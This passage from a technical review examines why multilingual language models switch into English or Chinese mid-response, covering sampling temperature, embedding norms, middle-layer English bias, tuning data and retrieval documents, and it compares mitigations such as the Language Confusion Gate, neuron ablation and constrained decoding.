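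On monolingual prompts, the share of responses with a stray English word rose from 2.8% at temperature 0 to 13.5% at temperature 1. Since only the temperature changed, this is good evidence that a flatter distribution causes some switches. Most of the increase came between temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, and its size varied by language. In Arabic, the word-level pass rate (the share of responses without a stray English word) fell only from 97.6% to 95.9%. Changing the nucleus threshold, p, had less effect. At temperature 0.3, lowering p from 0.75 to 0.1 raised the average word-level pass rate from 96.3% to 97.4%.

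Temperature had much less effect on switches that cover a whole line or response. When an English prompt asked for a reply in another language, almost a third of the responses failed even without random sampling (T = 0), because the model's most probable continuation was already in the wrong language.

Results from beam search point the same way. Under this method, the software keeps several partial responses at each step and ends with the one that is most probable as a whole. Going from one beam to ten raised Command R's monolingual word-level pass rate from 97.8% to 99.0%, but lowered its cross-lingual line-level pass rate from 74.1% to 68.4%. A more thorough search for probable text therefore removed stray words and produced more lines in the wrong language. (A single beam should match T = 0, yet the paper's cross-lingual figures for the two are 74.1% and 68.1%, so comparisons are safer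 within one experiment than between them.)

### When the wrong-language token ranks first

*Language Confusion Gate* found the same problem at the level of single tokens. In Qwen3-8B, the wrong-language token ranked first in 56.74% of cases, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time. The measurement doesn't show whether that token was also the right word.

This is compatible with the finding that switches begin where the model is uncertain, because a token can rank first even in a flat distribution. In the toy example, "fox" ranks first with a probability of only 0.365. If we exchange the logits of "fox" and 狐狸, entropy at T = 1 stays at 2.20 bits, but the Chinese word now has a 42% chance of selection at T = 1, 66% at T = 0.5 and 100% at T = 0.3. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the Chinese word certain here, whereas it removed the word in the original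 example.

The two papers also define confusion points differently. Marchisio and colleagues count a position only if the model switched languages there. *Language Confusion Gate* counts any position where the candidates for sampling include a token in a different language from the previous token, even if the software doesn't draw it. The 56.74% is therefore not the share of actual switches in which the wrong-language token ranked first.

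Greedy decoding only reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 4.5% to 4.2%. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose that at 57 of 100 confusion points, the wrong-language token ranks first and has a 60% chance of selection, while at the other 43 it ranks lower and has a 20% chance. Random sampling would produce about 43 switches in total. Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, so it would switch at all 57 points where the wrong-language token ranks first and at none of the others, raising the total to 57.

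### After the first wrong token

A single sampled token can change the language of the rest of a response only if the model continues in that token's language. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) tested this by correcting only the first token in the wrong language.

One experiment used Llama3-8B, which often replies in English to prompts in other languages, and a version of it further trained on multilingual conversations. Whenever Llama3-8B switched languages, fastText was used to find the confusion point, and the token there was replaced with the one the multilingual version produced for the same prompt. The line-level pass rate, averaged over 15 languages, rose from 36.5% to 68.9%. The multilingual version scored 96.8%, so replacing one token closed just over half the gap. The gain was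 largest in Italian, from 34% to 86%, and much smaller in Turkish, from 33% to 50%.

This is strong evidence that an early token can determine the language of what follows. But 31% of responses still failed, so the first token isn't the whole problem. Nie and colleagues trace the failures to the model's last layers, which normally convert an idea into words in the target language.

The experiment doesn't show that low confidence produced the first wrong token, because Llama3-8B may have given the English token a probability near 1. The replacement came from a better multilingual model, so it may have been a word that Llama3-8B would rarely generate. Using Llama3-8B's own most probable token in the right language instead would show how much of the gain came from the language alone.

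Training can make a similar correction permanent. Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, had a model generate responses, found the first wrong-language token in each, and took the 16 most probable candidates at that position. They generated up to three more tokens after each candidate to check its language, then adjusted the model to make right-language candidates more likely and the others less likely. The size of each adjustment depends on

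Aᵢ = πᵢ (Rᵢ − μ) / Z

where πᵢ is the candidate's probability, Rᵢ its reward for being in the right language, μ the probability-weighted average reward, and Z a constant that makes the absolute values add up to 1. If English is the right language in the toy example at T = 1, 狐狸 gets −0.5. The four English words share +0.5 in proportion to their probabilities, so "fox" gets 0.21 and "after" 0.07. Their order stays the same, which helps to preserve what the model has learned.

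Choo and colleagues tested this on four models in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. The average share of responses without a wrong-language word rose from 96.68% to 99.19%, while average accuracy on other tasks fell only slightly, from 58.35% to 58.08%. Ordinary fine-tuning on whole responses raised the share to 99.14% but cut accuracy to 50.71%. These figures don't count English words as errors. With English words counted, retraining raised the share from 63.27% to 77.59% and lowered accuracy from 58.24% to 56.17%.

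Training also made wrong-language tokens outside the trained candidates less likely. In a smaller test with eight candidates, three of them in the wrong language, lowering the probability of those three also lowered the probability of other wrong-language tokens that had received no training signal. This suggests that the model internally treats tokens of one language partly as a group, and that a confusion point is partly a choice between languages as well as between words.

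### Why a wrong-language token can score too high

One source of high scores is the length of a token's output embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token in the last layer. The model compares this list with its hidden state, a list of numbers computed from the text so far. *Language Confusion Gate* splits the resulting logit into three factors:

logitᵢ = h · eᵢ = ‖h‖ × ‖eᵢ‖ × cos(h, eᵢ)

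Here h is the hidden state and eᵢ is the embedding of token i. The double bars denote length, or norm, and the cosine measures how closely h and eᵢ point in the same direction. The norm of h is the same for every candidate token, so the ranking depends on the cosine and the norm of eᵢ.

Suppose the hidden state has a norm of 10. A Hebrew token whose embedding has a norm of 1.0 and a cosine of 0.30 with the hidden state gets a logit of 3.0. A Chinese token with a norm of 1.2 and a cosine of 0.27 gets 3.24. If these are the only candidates at T = 1, the Chinese token has a 56% chance of being sampled, even though the Hebrew token has the higher cosine. Dividing each logit by its token's embedding norm gives 3.0 for the Hebrew token and 2.7 for the Chinese one, which puts the Hebrew token first.

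To see which languages benefit, the researchers took the 5% of tokens with the largest norms in each model and calculated what share of each language family's tokens fell in that group. If norms were unrelated to language, each share would be about 5%.

| Model | Latin alphabet | Chinese and Japanese | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.61% | 10.74% | 0.14% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.50% | 6.52% | 0.07% |
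| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.95% | 4.38% | 1.34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.04% | 0.94% | 2.40% |
| GPT-OSS | 7.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Tokens in other scripts are consistently rare among those with the largest norms. The paper calls this group "low-resource", but it includes every script outside the first two groups, so Russian and Korean count as low-resource and Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet, does not. Chinese and Japanese have an advantage only in the Qwen models. In Gemma, their tokens are less common among the largest norms than those of the other scripts.

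A token's embedding norm doesn't always rise with its frequency in training. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026), output norms early in the training of OLMo-1B, a small open model, rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell for the most common tokens. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier studies in which frequent tokens had smaller embedding norms than rare ones. A Bengali token may have a small norm because it is rare, but the most common English tokens don't necessarily have the largest norms.

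*Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that a fixed bias vector near the output of older models such as GPT-2 also shifts predictions according to word frequency. Correcting for embedding norms would probably leave some of that effect.

Uncertainty might strengthen the pull of common tokens. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, identified neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. If such a neuron adds 0.1 times the natural logarithm, a token that is 100 times as common as another gains 0.46 on it, which multiplies its odds against the rarer token by 1.58. In Pythia 410M, a small model, the output was closer to overall token frequencies when entropy was high. Part of this correlation is expected, because a flat distribution is usually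 closer to overall frequencies than a sharply peaked one. In a model trained mostly on English, the effect could favour English tokens when entropy is high, but Stolfo and colleagues did not test language switching.

Norms can't explain every switch. English and Chinese tokens both tend to have large norms in the Qwen models, so neither language has a clear advantage. Switches can also occur in either direction between two languages with small norms, such as Thai and Hebrew. The nine confusion points in Command R were switches from Chinese to English, the kind of switch that norms explain least well.

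### How the Language Confusion Gate works

Because norms explain only some errors, *Language Confusion Gate* uses the corrected logits to train a small network, the gate, rather than to choose words directly. The gate runs alongside the unchanged language model and predicts which kinds of token should be allowed next.

Every token belongs to one of four families: Chinese and Japanese, Latin, other scripts, or symbols. To create a training example, the researchers divided the model's logits by the embedding norms, kept the most probable tokens and recorded their families. The gate learned to predict those families from the hidden state. The training data contained about 78,000 samples in more than 200 languages.

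During generation, the gate blocks tokens from families it predicts to be inappropriate, but only when one of them could otherwise be drawn. Several rules limit the damage from a wrong prediction. The gate never blocks symbols or tokens in other scripts, and it always allows the family of the last token that wasn't a symbol. It also blocks nothing if none of the model's leading candidates come from an allowed family.

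The next table shows the share of translations with stray characters, counting only texts whose reference translation has no Latin letters. "Plain gate" is a version trained without the norm correction.

| Model | Chinese or Japanese: no gate | Plain gate | Full gate | Latin: no gate | Plain gate | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 12.1% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
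| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 8.4% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The norm correction made a large difference for Llama and Qwen3-8B but hardly any for Gemma. Gemma already had few errors, and other scripts are at less of a disadvantage in it. This pattern fits the norm explanation, although four models are too few to establish it. The plain gate also removed many errors, so the hidden state contains usable information about the right language even without the correction.

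Translation quality stayed level or improved slightly. On a multilingual knowledge test, accuracy changed by less than one point in all four models. On programming problems that the models could reason about first, the gate cut stray Chinese characters in Qwen3-8B's responses from 1.50% to 0.06%. The share of problems the model solved on the first attempt fell from 67.94% to 67.19%, and the share solved within ten attempts fell from 86.67% to 84.36%.

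The gate also blocks some legitimate code-switching. On texts whose reference translations contain Latin letters, the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with such letters fell from 46.34% to 25.90%, compared with 38.36% for the references. In a separate check, the gate allowed 86.7% of the English insertions that human reviewers had judged natural. It can't prevent a switch from Spanish to English, because both belong to the Latin script family, and it would also miss a switch from Thai to Hebrew.

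A simpler method uses the model's own uncertainty to decide when to intervene. Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026), in *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, add a fixed amount α to the logits of all tokens in the target language. In the toy example at T = 1, adding 1 to the four English logits would lower the probability of 狐狸 from 14.1% to 5.7% and remove it from the nucleus. Their adaptive version adds the boost only when

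|a − b| < β

where a is the probability of the top token in the target language, b is that of the top token outside it, and β is a threshold between 0 and 1.

In tests of Llama3 8B on news summaries in eight languages, an average of 6.5% of summaries came out in the wrong language when the prompt specified which one to use. The constant boost reduced this to 1.4% and the adaptive boost to 1.5%. The similar results suggest that many switches begin where two languages have nearly equal probability. This evidence is weaker if β is close to 1, because the adaptive method then adds the boost almost everywhere.

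### Why an uncertain token doesn't mean an uncertain answer

Token-level uncertainty explains stray words from another language in sampled text fairly well. These words start at positions with high entropy and become more common at higher temperatures. Uncertainty explains less well why some replies stay in the wrong language under greedy decoding, where the wrong-language tokens are the most probable ones. Neither kind of switch shows that the model had low confidence in its answer.

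Token entropy combines uncertainty about the language with uncertainty about the word:

H(token) = H(language) + Σ P(language) × H(token within that language)

In the toy example at T = 1, English has 85.9% of the probability and Chinese 14.1%, so the first term, the uncertainty about language, is 0.59 bits. The remaining 1.61 bits come from the choice among English words. We can also group tokens by meaning, as Farquhar and colleagues do with whole answers. 狐狸 means "fox", and combining the two lowers entropy from 2.20 to 1.77 bits. The 0.43-bit difference is uncertainty about which language to write "fox" in. Reporting these parts separately at real confusion points would show whether the model was choosing between languages, words or ideas.

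Evidence from longer answers suggests that the choice is often about which language to use rather than what to say. In *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Xu and Xie (2025) gave two models questions in Chinese, Arabic or Russian with reference passages in a different language. The models often began reasoning in the language of the question and switched partway through. When Llama3-8B answered Chinese questions from English passages, translating the switched answers back into Chinese raised the average overlap with the reference answers from 0.182 to 0.263, so at least some of the switched answers had the right content.

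GPT-4o judged that 42% to 63% of the answers matched the reference in meaning, depending on the model and the languages. Li and colleagues conclude that switching comes from unstable generation rather than a failure to understand. The match rates support this less strongly than they appear to, because many answers were wrong and the figures don't compare switched answers with unswitched ones. The types of error are more informative. In about 55% to 74% of switched outputs, the main problem was a name in a different spelling or script, like "Paris" in a Bengali sentence. In roughly 17% to 31%, it was a shift to a different or less specific answer.

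The language itself can also make a distribution flat. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) attributes flatter next-token distributions in low-resource languages partly to tokenisation, which usually splits words in these languages into more pieces, each of which the model has seen less often. A model may therefore have higher token entropy in Urdu than in English on a question it can answer easily in both. Marchisio and colleagues suspect that such under-trained tokens lead to stray English words because no token in the right language has a high enough probability to compete, but they did not test this.

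Doubt about the answer could still contribute to language switching. If a model assigns similar probabilities to three cities, its next-token distribution will be flat where it has to name one, and an English name may enter the nucleus there. Such switches should cluster where the answer appears. The examples from Command R don't fit that pattern, since "called" and "would" are ordinary words that could occur in any answer. They are also a poor test of it, because Marchisio and colleagues removed from their benchmark the prompts answerable in a single word or phrase, where doubt about an answer is easiest to measure.

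## Why the output usually falls back to English

A model that is unsure of its next token can switch to any language it knows, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain why the wrong language is usually English. Good evidence supports two other causes. Many models lean towards English in their middle layers and convert to the user's language only near the end, and tuning has taught some models to answer in English. Both causes can operate even when the model is sure of its answer.

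### Reading a model's middle layers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates the hidden state, and computes the logits from the final hidden state. The logit lens computes them earlier, from the hidden state of a middle layer:

token = argmax softmax(W h)

Here h is the normalised hidden state at that layer and W is the matrix of output embeddings. The result is the token the model would rank highest if it stopped at that layer. The tuned lens adds a small learned correction for each layer, because a middle layer may encode information slightly differently from the last one.

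Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, applied the logit lens to four open models. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat with "eau", "lac" and "soleil", the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" in the middle layers before the French words appeared. Grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not appear in English first.

The researchers then had each model write 720 sentences and checked how often a word's English equivalent appeared in the earlier layers. For Chinese text, the share was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages, the most of the four. The Chinese figures are the easiest to interpret, because a word like "water" in the lens output could be either English or Dutch.

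An English word in a middle layer could still be a by-product that has no effect on the output. To test this, Schut and colleagues changed the hidden state while the model was writing. To steer it towards love, for example, they would add the difference between two hidden states:

h ← h + γ (h_love − h_hate)

γ sets the strength of the steering. Steering vectors made from English text generally worked better than vectors made from text in the output language, even when the output was French or Chinese. If the middle layers were neutral between languages, both should work about equally well. The steering result is stronger evidence than the lens readings because it shows an effect on what the model writes.

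The lens can only show tokens, so if a hidden state represents a concept that belongs to no language, the lens will still show the nearest word. That word may be English because the model was trained on so much English. Words in other languages also often take several tokens, which makes them harder to recognise from one reading. *CoCo-CoLa* (Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) points out that researchers still disagree about whether the middle layers use English or a language-neutral code. In either case, the last layers have to produce the user's language and can fail to do so.

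### Where correct and switched replies diverge

Nie and colleagues used the tuned lens to compare Llama3-8B replies that stayed in the user's language with replies that switched. The prompts were in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. At each layer, the researchers counted how many of the ten most probable tokens were English and how many were in the user's language. For switched replies, they made these counts just before the first token in the wrong language.

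English tokens dominated the early and middle layers in both correct and switched replies. Tokens in the user's language rose steeply over the last few layers and overtook the English ones in correct replies, but not in switched ones. English dominance in the middle layers therefore can't be enough to cause a switch.

Part of this result was guaranteed. The model writes from the last layer's prediction, so English was always likely to rank high there when the model went on to write English. The useful finding is how late the two groups separate.

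Switching off parts of the network is a better test. Nie and colleagues looked at the neurons in Llama3-8B's feed-forward blocks, of which there are 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. They scored each neuron by how much it raised the log probability of the wrong-language token:

importance = log p(token with the neuron) − log p(token without it)

The highest-scoring neurons were concentrated in the final layers. The researchers then compared the model with the multilingual version from their token-replacement experiment and picked the 100 neurons whose importance had fallen most. They set those neurons to zero in the original model. The table shows the share of lines in the right language.

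| Language of the prompt | Original Llama3-8B | 100 neurons set to zero | Multilingual version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 39.8% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Chinese | 24.0% | 89.4% | 93.8% |
| Turkish | 37.6% | 57.3% | 96.9% |
| Korean | 23.5% | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Average of 14 languages | 35.7% | 77.8% | 97.9% |

Removing about 0.02% of these neurons more than doubled the share of lines in the right language. The choice of neurons mattered, since zeroing the 100 that appeared most often among the high-scoring neurons had no effect on the average. The edit came within ten points of multilingual training in only four of the 14 languages, although Nie and colleagues say it matches multilingual training for most of them. It also requires already having the multilingual version, which they used to find the neurons.

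Removing the 100 neurons from Llama3-8B did little damage on other tasks. Accuracy on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 46.4% to 44.9%, and accuracy on judging sentiment fell from 98.4% to 98.2%. Much of the switching therefore came from neurons that the model barely needed for these tasks. Nobody measured the model's confidence before and after the edit, but the edit is unlikely to have raised it much.

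### Models that lean less towards English

Some multilingual models do not pass through English in their intermediate layers. *LinguaMap* (2026) applied the logit lens to BLOOM-7.1B, an older open model, and to two Qwen3 models. In Qwen3-32B, English dominated until about layer 55, whatever the language of the question. The average probability of English in BLOOM stayed below 0.1 on prompts written entirely in another language. This result and Aya's lower figure suggest that the lean toward English comes from the mix of languages in training.

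BLOOM still often failed to reply in the user's language. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, it replied in French to only 17.2% of French questions and in Spanish to 50.2% of Spanish ones. It also did very poorly on the test, averaging 15.8% accuracy, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model without a bias toward English can therefore still fail to reply in the user's language, but BLOOM's results are a poor guide to how a capable model of this kind would behave.

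### English instructions around a question

Many applications put English instructions around the user's text. *LinguaMap* tested how this affects Qwen3-32B by giving it MMLU questions in two forms. In one, the instructions and the question were in the same language. In the other, the instructions were in English and only the question was in the user's language. Consistency is the share of replies whose main language matched the question's.

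| Language of the question | Consistency, all in one language | Consistency, English instructions | Accuracy, all in one language | Accuracy, English instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.3% | 0.3% | 76.3% | 76.0% |
| French | 0.9% | 1.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Arabic | 48.4% | 1.3% | 6.4% | 43.6% |
| Hindi | 69.1% | 14.1% | 34.2% | 49.4% |
| Japanese | 52.3% | 25.0% | 43.7% | 60.9% |

The average consistency scores mentioned earlier, 45.17% and 8.35%, aren't directly comparable, because only the first includes English questions. The same is true of the average accuracies, 51.77% and 60.5%. Across the five languages in the table, average consistency fell from 34.2% to 8.35% and average accuracy rose from 46.7% to 60.5%.

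The Spanish and French results are hard to reconcile with the popular explanation that a model switches to English only when it doesn't know the answer. Qwen3-32B almost never replied in Spanish or French, yet it got about three-quarters of the questions right. If the explanation were correct, it should have replied to most of them in the language of the question.

The rise in accuracy is harder to interpret because most of it came from Arabic, where the model's original 6.4% was far below the 25% expected from guessing. Such a low score suggests that many replies were incomplete or in a form the scoring program couldn't read. English instructions may have corrected the format of the answers without helping the model work them out.

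A deployment team can't use distance from English to predict which languages will fail. Marchisio and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Llama 2 70B passed 95.7% of the time in Spanish and never in Korean. But Qwen3-32B had the reverse pattern on MMLU, with its worst results in Spanish and French.

*LinguaMap* then tried to fix the problem by training only the last few layers of Qwen3-32B, about 5% of its parameters. The training examples covered five business subjects, and each had English instructions but reasoning and an answer in the language of the question. The results on the other MMLU subjects, still with English instructions, were as follows.

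| Training | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 60.5% |
| All layers | 99.9% | 78.8% |
| Last few layers | 99.6% | 74.4% |
| Randomly chosen layers | 98.3% | 1.7% |

Training only the last layers worked nearly as well as training the whole model. Training random layers also raised consistency above 98%, but it ruined the model's answers. So training other layers can change the output language too, but training the last layers does it without breaking the rest of the model.

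### What tuning teaches about the reply language

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning, which trains it on requests paired with good responses. Marchisio and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning on prompts in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese. The figures are average line-level pass rates.

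| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% |
| Command R+ | 78.4% | 99.2% |

The Llama models went from almost always responding in the user's language to rarely doing so, while Cohere's Command models improved. Llama 2's base version could still write in Korean, despite any bias toward English in its middle layers. But the base figures don't show that it could answer questions in Korean, because a base model passes the test even if it responds to a Korean question with more Korean questions.

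The difference is probably due to the language of the tuning data. If every request and response is in English, "reply in English" and "reply in the user's language" fit the data equally well, so the model could learn either rule.

Marchisio and colleagues tested this by tuning the Command R base model in several ways. After instruction tuning, they applied preference tuning, which trains a model towards the better of two responses.

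| Version of Command R base | Line-level, monolingual | Word-level, monolingual | Line-level, cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 86.2% | 98.7% | 1.1% |
| No tuning, five examples in the prompt | 99.0% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| English instruction tuning | 77.8% | 96.2% | 78.3% |
| English instruction and preference tuning | 74.3% | 90.9% | 85.7% |
| Multilingual instruction tuning | 98.3% | 95.5% | 78.2% |
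| Multilingual instruction and preference tuning | 98.9% | 93.4% | 89.4% |

English-only tuning lowered the monolingual line-level pass rate. Multilingual tuning raised it to 98.3%, even though 90% of the instruction data was in English, so a small share of other languages was enough to teach the model to answer in the language of the prompt. But stray English words became more common with both kinds of tuning.

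The English-only result supports the explanation for Llama, but the effect is much smaller. Command R lost 8.4 points from English instruction tuning, while Llama 2 70B lost more than 90. The two sets of languages differ, but not enough to explain the gap. Meta's tuning probably differed in other ways, such as how long it ran or how much data it used.

The five-example result shows that the base model needed very little help to answer in the prompt's language, since the examples were in other languages and changed none of its weights. But a single example lowered the finished Command R's monolingual pass rate from 98.6% to 68.3%. A prompt template with an example in the wrong language could therefore make a model switch languages when it normally almost never does.

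Tuning doesn't always make models reply in English more often. Oh and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 3.1 models on prompts that mixed Korean and English. Tuning on human preferences made the models reply in Korean more often, including when the reply should have been in English.

### Right answers in the wrong language

Rahmati and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a model can learn a fact and still answer in English when asked about it in another language. They tuned four small models to answer factual questions from memory, using the same questions in seven languages. They trained one version of each model on the English questions and answers, and each of the other versions on a single other language, such as Hindi. The researchers then asked every version questions in languages other than English and accepted correct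 answers in either the question's language or English.

Their main measure, the CoCo-CoLa ratio, is the share of right answers that are in the language of the question:

ratio = C(own) / (C(own) + C(English))

C(own) is the number of right answers in the language of the question, and C(English) is the number in English. The calculation leaves out questions whose answer is the same in both languages, as many names are.

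| Model and question language | Right answers, English-tuned | Ratio, English-tuned | Right answers, tuned on the question's language | Ratio, tuned on the question's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, French | 58.6% | 12.3% | 66.0% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Portuguese | 60.8% | 11.5% | 42.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, German | 64.6% | 15.2% | 60.2% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, Hindi | 47.8% | 9.4% | 49.7% | 97.2% |

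The English-tuned Gemma answered nearly as many Hindi questions correctly as the Hindi-tuned one, but it gave over 90% of its correct answers in English. If only Hindi answers counted, its score would be 4.5% instead of 47.8%, and it might appear not to know the facts.

The ratio counts only right answers, so ignorance can't explain it. Some right answers may have been lucky guesses, but these are rare on open-ended questions. Rahmati and colleagues didn't measure confidence, so the model may have been unsure of some answers it got right. Even so, nearly 90% of the right answers to French questions came out in English, and the model is unlikely to have been unsure of nearly all of them.

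Retraining the later layers fixed most of the problem. With only 200 examples per language, it raised the average ratio to 87.5% in Gemma 3 4B and 86.9% in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the languages in this study are European, and the models are small, so the results may differ for Bengali or a larger model.

A learned preference for English can't by itself explain why models switch to English more often on harder questions. If tuning taught a model to answer 88% of Bengali questions in English, whatever their topic, it would switch as often on an easy question about the capital of France as on a hard seating problem. The preference could explain the rise only if it were stronger for harder kinds of question, which could happen if nearly all the competition maths in the training data was in English.

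### When the documents are in another language

Many chatbots search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Li and colleagues tested what happens when those documents aren't in the user's language. They translated 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, with their answers and supporting passages, into English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. They varied only the language of the documents, and kept the instructions, the question and four worked examples in the user's language.

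On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, Llama3-8B answered Chinese questions in Chinese 92.0% of the time when the documents were also Chinese. The rate was 79.5% with Russian documents, 77.7% with Arabic and 68.4% with English.

When the model switched languages, it usually wrote in English, even if neither the question nor the documents were in English. On the MuSiQue dataset, over 90% of Llama3-8B's wrong-language answers were in English when the prompt combined Russian and Chinese, so the model wasn't just copying the language of the documents. The exceptions mostly involved Arabic. On the DuReader dataset, only 32.3% of Llama3-8B's wrong-language answers were in English when the question and documents were both in Arabic.

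The worked examples made switching more common, although they were in the user's language. With English documents and Chinese questions, adding them improved the answers but lowered language consistency from 88.3% to 68.4%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop partly to longer reasoning, which gives the model more chances to switch, but their breakdown by length offers little support for this explanation. With English documents, 68.5% of answers under 50 tokens were in Chinese, compared with 73.3% of those over 200 tokens. Length could still matter, because only about 15 in 1,000 answers were over 200 tokens and switching to English may itself shorten an answer.

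### Does the model still understand the question?

Li and colleagues attribute the switching to unstable generation rather than a failure to understand. GPT-4o's match rates of 42% to 63% don't show whether this explanation is correct, because the paper gives no comparable rates for documents in the user's language.

The overlap between each answer and the reference answer does allow a comparison. The table shows Llama3-8B's average overlap on HotpotQA, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the third column of figures, the same model translated its wrong-language answers back into the user's language.

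| Language of the question | Documents in the same language | English documents | English documents, answers translated back | English documents, soft constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.341 | 0.182 | 0.263 | 0.306 |
| Arabic | 0.366 | 0.294 | 0.331 | 0.352 |
| Russian | 0.373 | 0.333 | 0.388 | 0.422 |

If the answer's language were the only problem, translating the answer back should recover the whole loss. It did in Russian, but in Chinese and Arabic it recovered only about half. The remaining loss could come from weaker understanding of English documents, reasoning that suffered when the language changed partway through, or translation errors. The claim that comprehension is intact is therefore fairly well supported for Russian, but not for the other two languages.

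The last column shows results for soft constrained decoding, which Li and colleagues designed to reduce switching without retraining. From about the sixth token, it multiplies the logits of tokens in the user's language by 1.1 and those of tokens in other languages by 0.9. Punctuation, digits and other shared symbols keep their original logits.

The effect depends heavily on the size of the logits. Suppose a Chinese token and an English token both have a logit of 20, so each has a 50% chance. The method changes the logits to 22 and 18, which gives the Chinese token a 98% chance. In the earlier toy example, where the logits are close to zero, the same method would lower the probability of 狐狸 only from 14.1% to 14.0%. It would also raise that token's logit, because multiplying −0.20 by 0.9 gives −0.18. The same settings could therefore have a strong effect in one model and almost none in another.

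In Llama3-8B, the method raised consistency for Chinese questions with English documents from 68.4% to 90.6%. It also gave better answers than translating afterwards in all three languages. Blocking other languages completely worked much less well. The model's average reasoning length fell from 104 tokens to 39, and overlap with the reference fell from 0.182 to 0.155. A model may need a few foreign tokens, such as the names in an English document, to finish its reasoning.

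### When the fallback is Chinese

Models from Chinese developers sometimes fall back to Chinese instead of English. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) found this while adapting Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B for Korean. The first training stage taught the model to write shorter, plainer responses, and a later stage taught it to avoid stereotyped answers to social questions. Han tested the model after each stage on the same 637 Korean prompts, which were unrelated to stereotypes.

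| Version | Responses with stray non-Korean characters | Chinese characters per 10,000 | Median length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.8-27B | 9.1% | 2.2 | at least 1,329 |
| After style training | 4.9% | 5.1 | 152 |
| After style and safety training | 20.7% | 30.7 | 165 |

The middle column counts only simplified Chinese, which accounts for the whole increase after safety training. Stray Latin letters, which Han counted separately, hardly changed. Response length hardly changed either, so longer responses don't explain the increase. Length does matter when comparing these versions with the original. The original had stray characters in a larger share of its responses than the style-trained version, but only because its responses were so long, and per character it wrote less than half as much Chinese.

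The prompts were identical at every stage, so harder questions can't explain the increase in Chinese. The safety stage also raised the share of "unknown" answers from 80.1% to 92.8% on social questions that gave too little information to answer. Han's comparison traces both increases to one round of training and shows that they can occur together on entirely different prompts. Someone who saw only the finished model might take both as signs of low confidence.

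When Han used the original Qwen model to generate training text, telling it not to write in Chinese did not change the share of contaminated responses. Penalising about 95,000 tokens during generation cut that share from 17.1% to zero. *Smoothie-Qwen* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead lowered the probability of unwanted tokens without blocking them. This removed over 95% of unintended Chinese output from a Qwen model and preserved its accuracy on multilingual benchmarks.

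These errors more likely come from the large embedding norms that *Language Confusion Gate* found for Chinese tokens in Qwen models, although no one has tested this in Han's model. Middle layers that lean toward English don't explain the errors, because the lens readings from Qwen3-32B showed mostly English, and a failed conversion to Korean should therefore leave English words behind.

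## Whether switching languages helps a model reason

A model may also switch to English because doing so helps it reach the right answer. Training that rewards right answers could then teach it to use English on hard problems, even when it is confident. There is fairly good evidence that switching sometimes helps, but the benefit varies greatly with the language, the problems and the model's training.

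### How rewards for right answers can favour switching

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes an example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned a reward for a right answer and another for following the required format, but nothing for the reasoning itself. GRPO, the training method mentioned earlier, then scored each attempt against the others at the same question:

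Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i. Training makes attempts with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely.

Suppose a model attempts a Chinese problem 16 times. Twelve attempts are entirely in Chinese, and 5 of those are right. The other 4 mix in some English, and 3 of those are right. Half the attempts succeed, so each right answer scores +1 and each wrong one −1. The mixed attempts average +0.5 and the Chinese ones −0.17. Training therefore favours mixing, although language isn't part of the reward.

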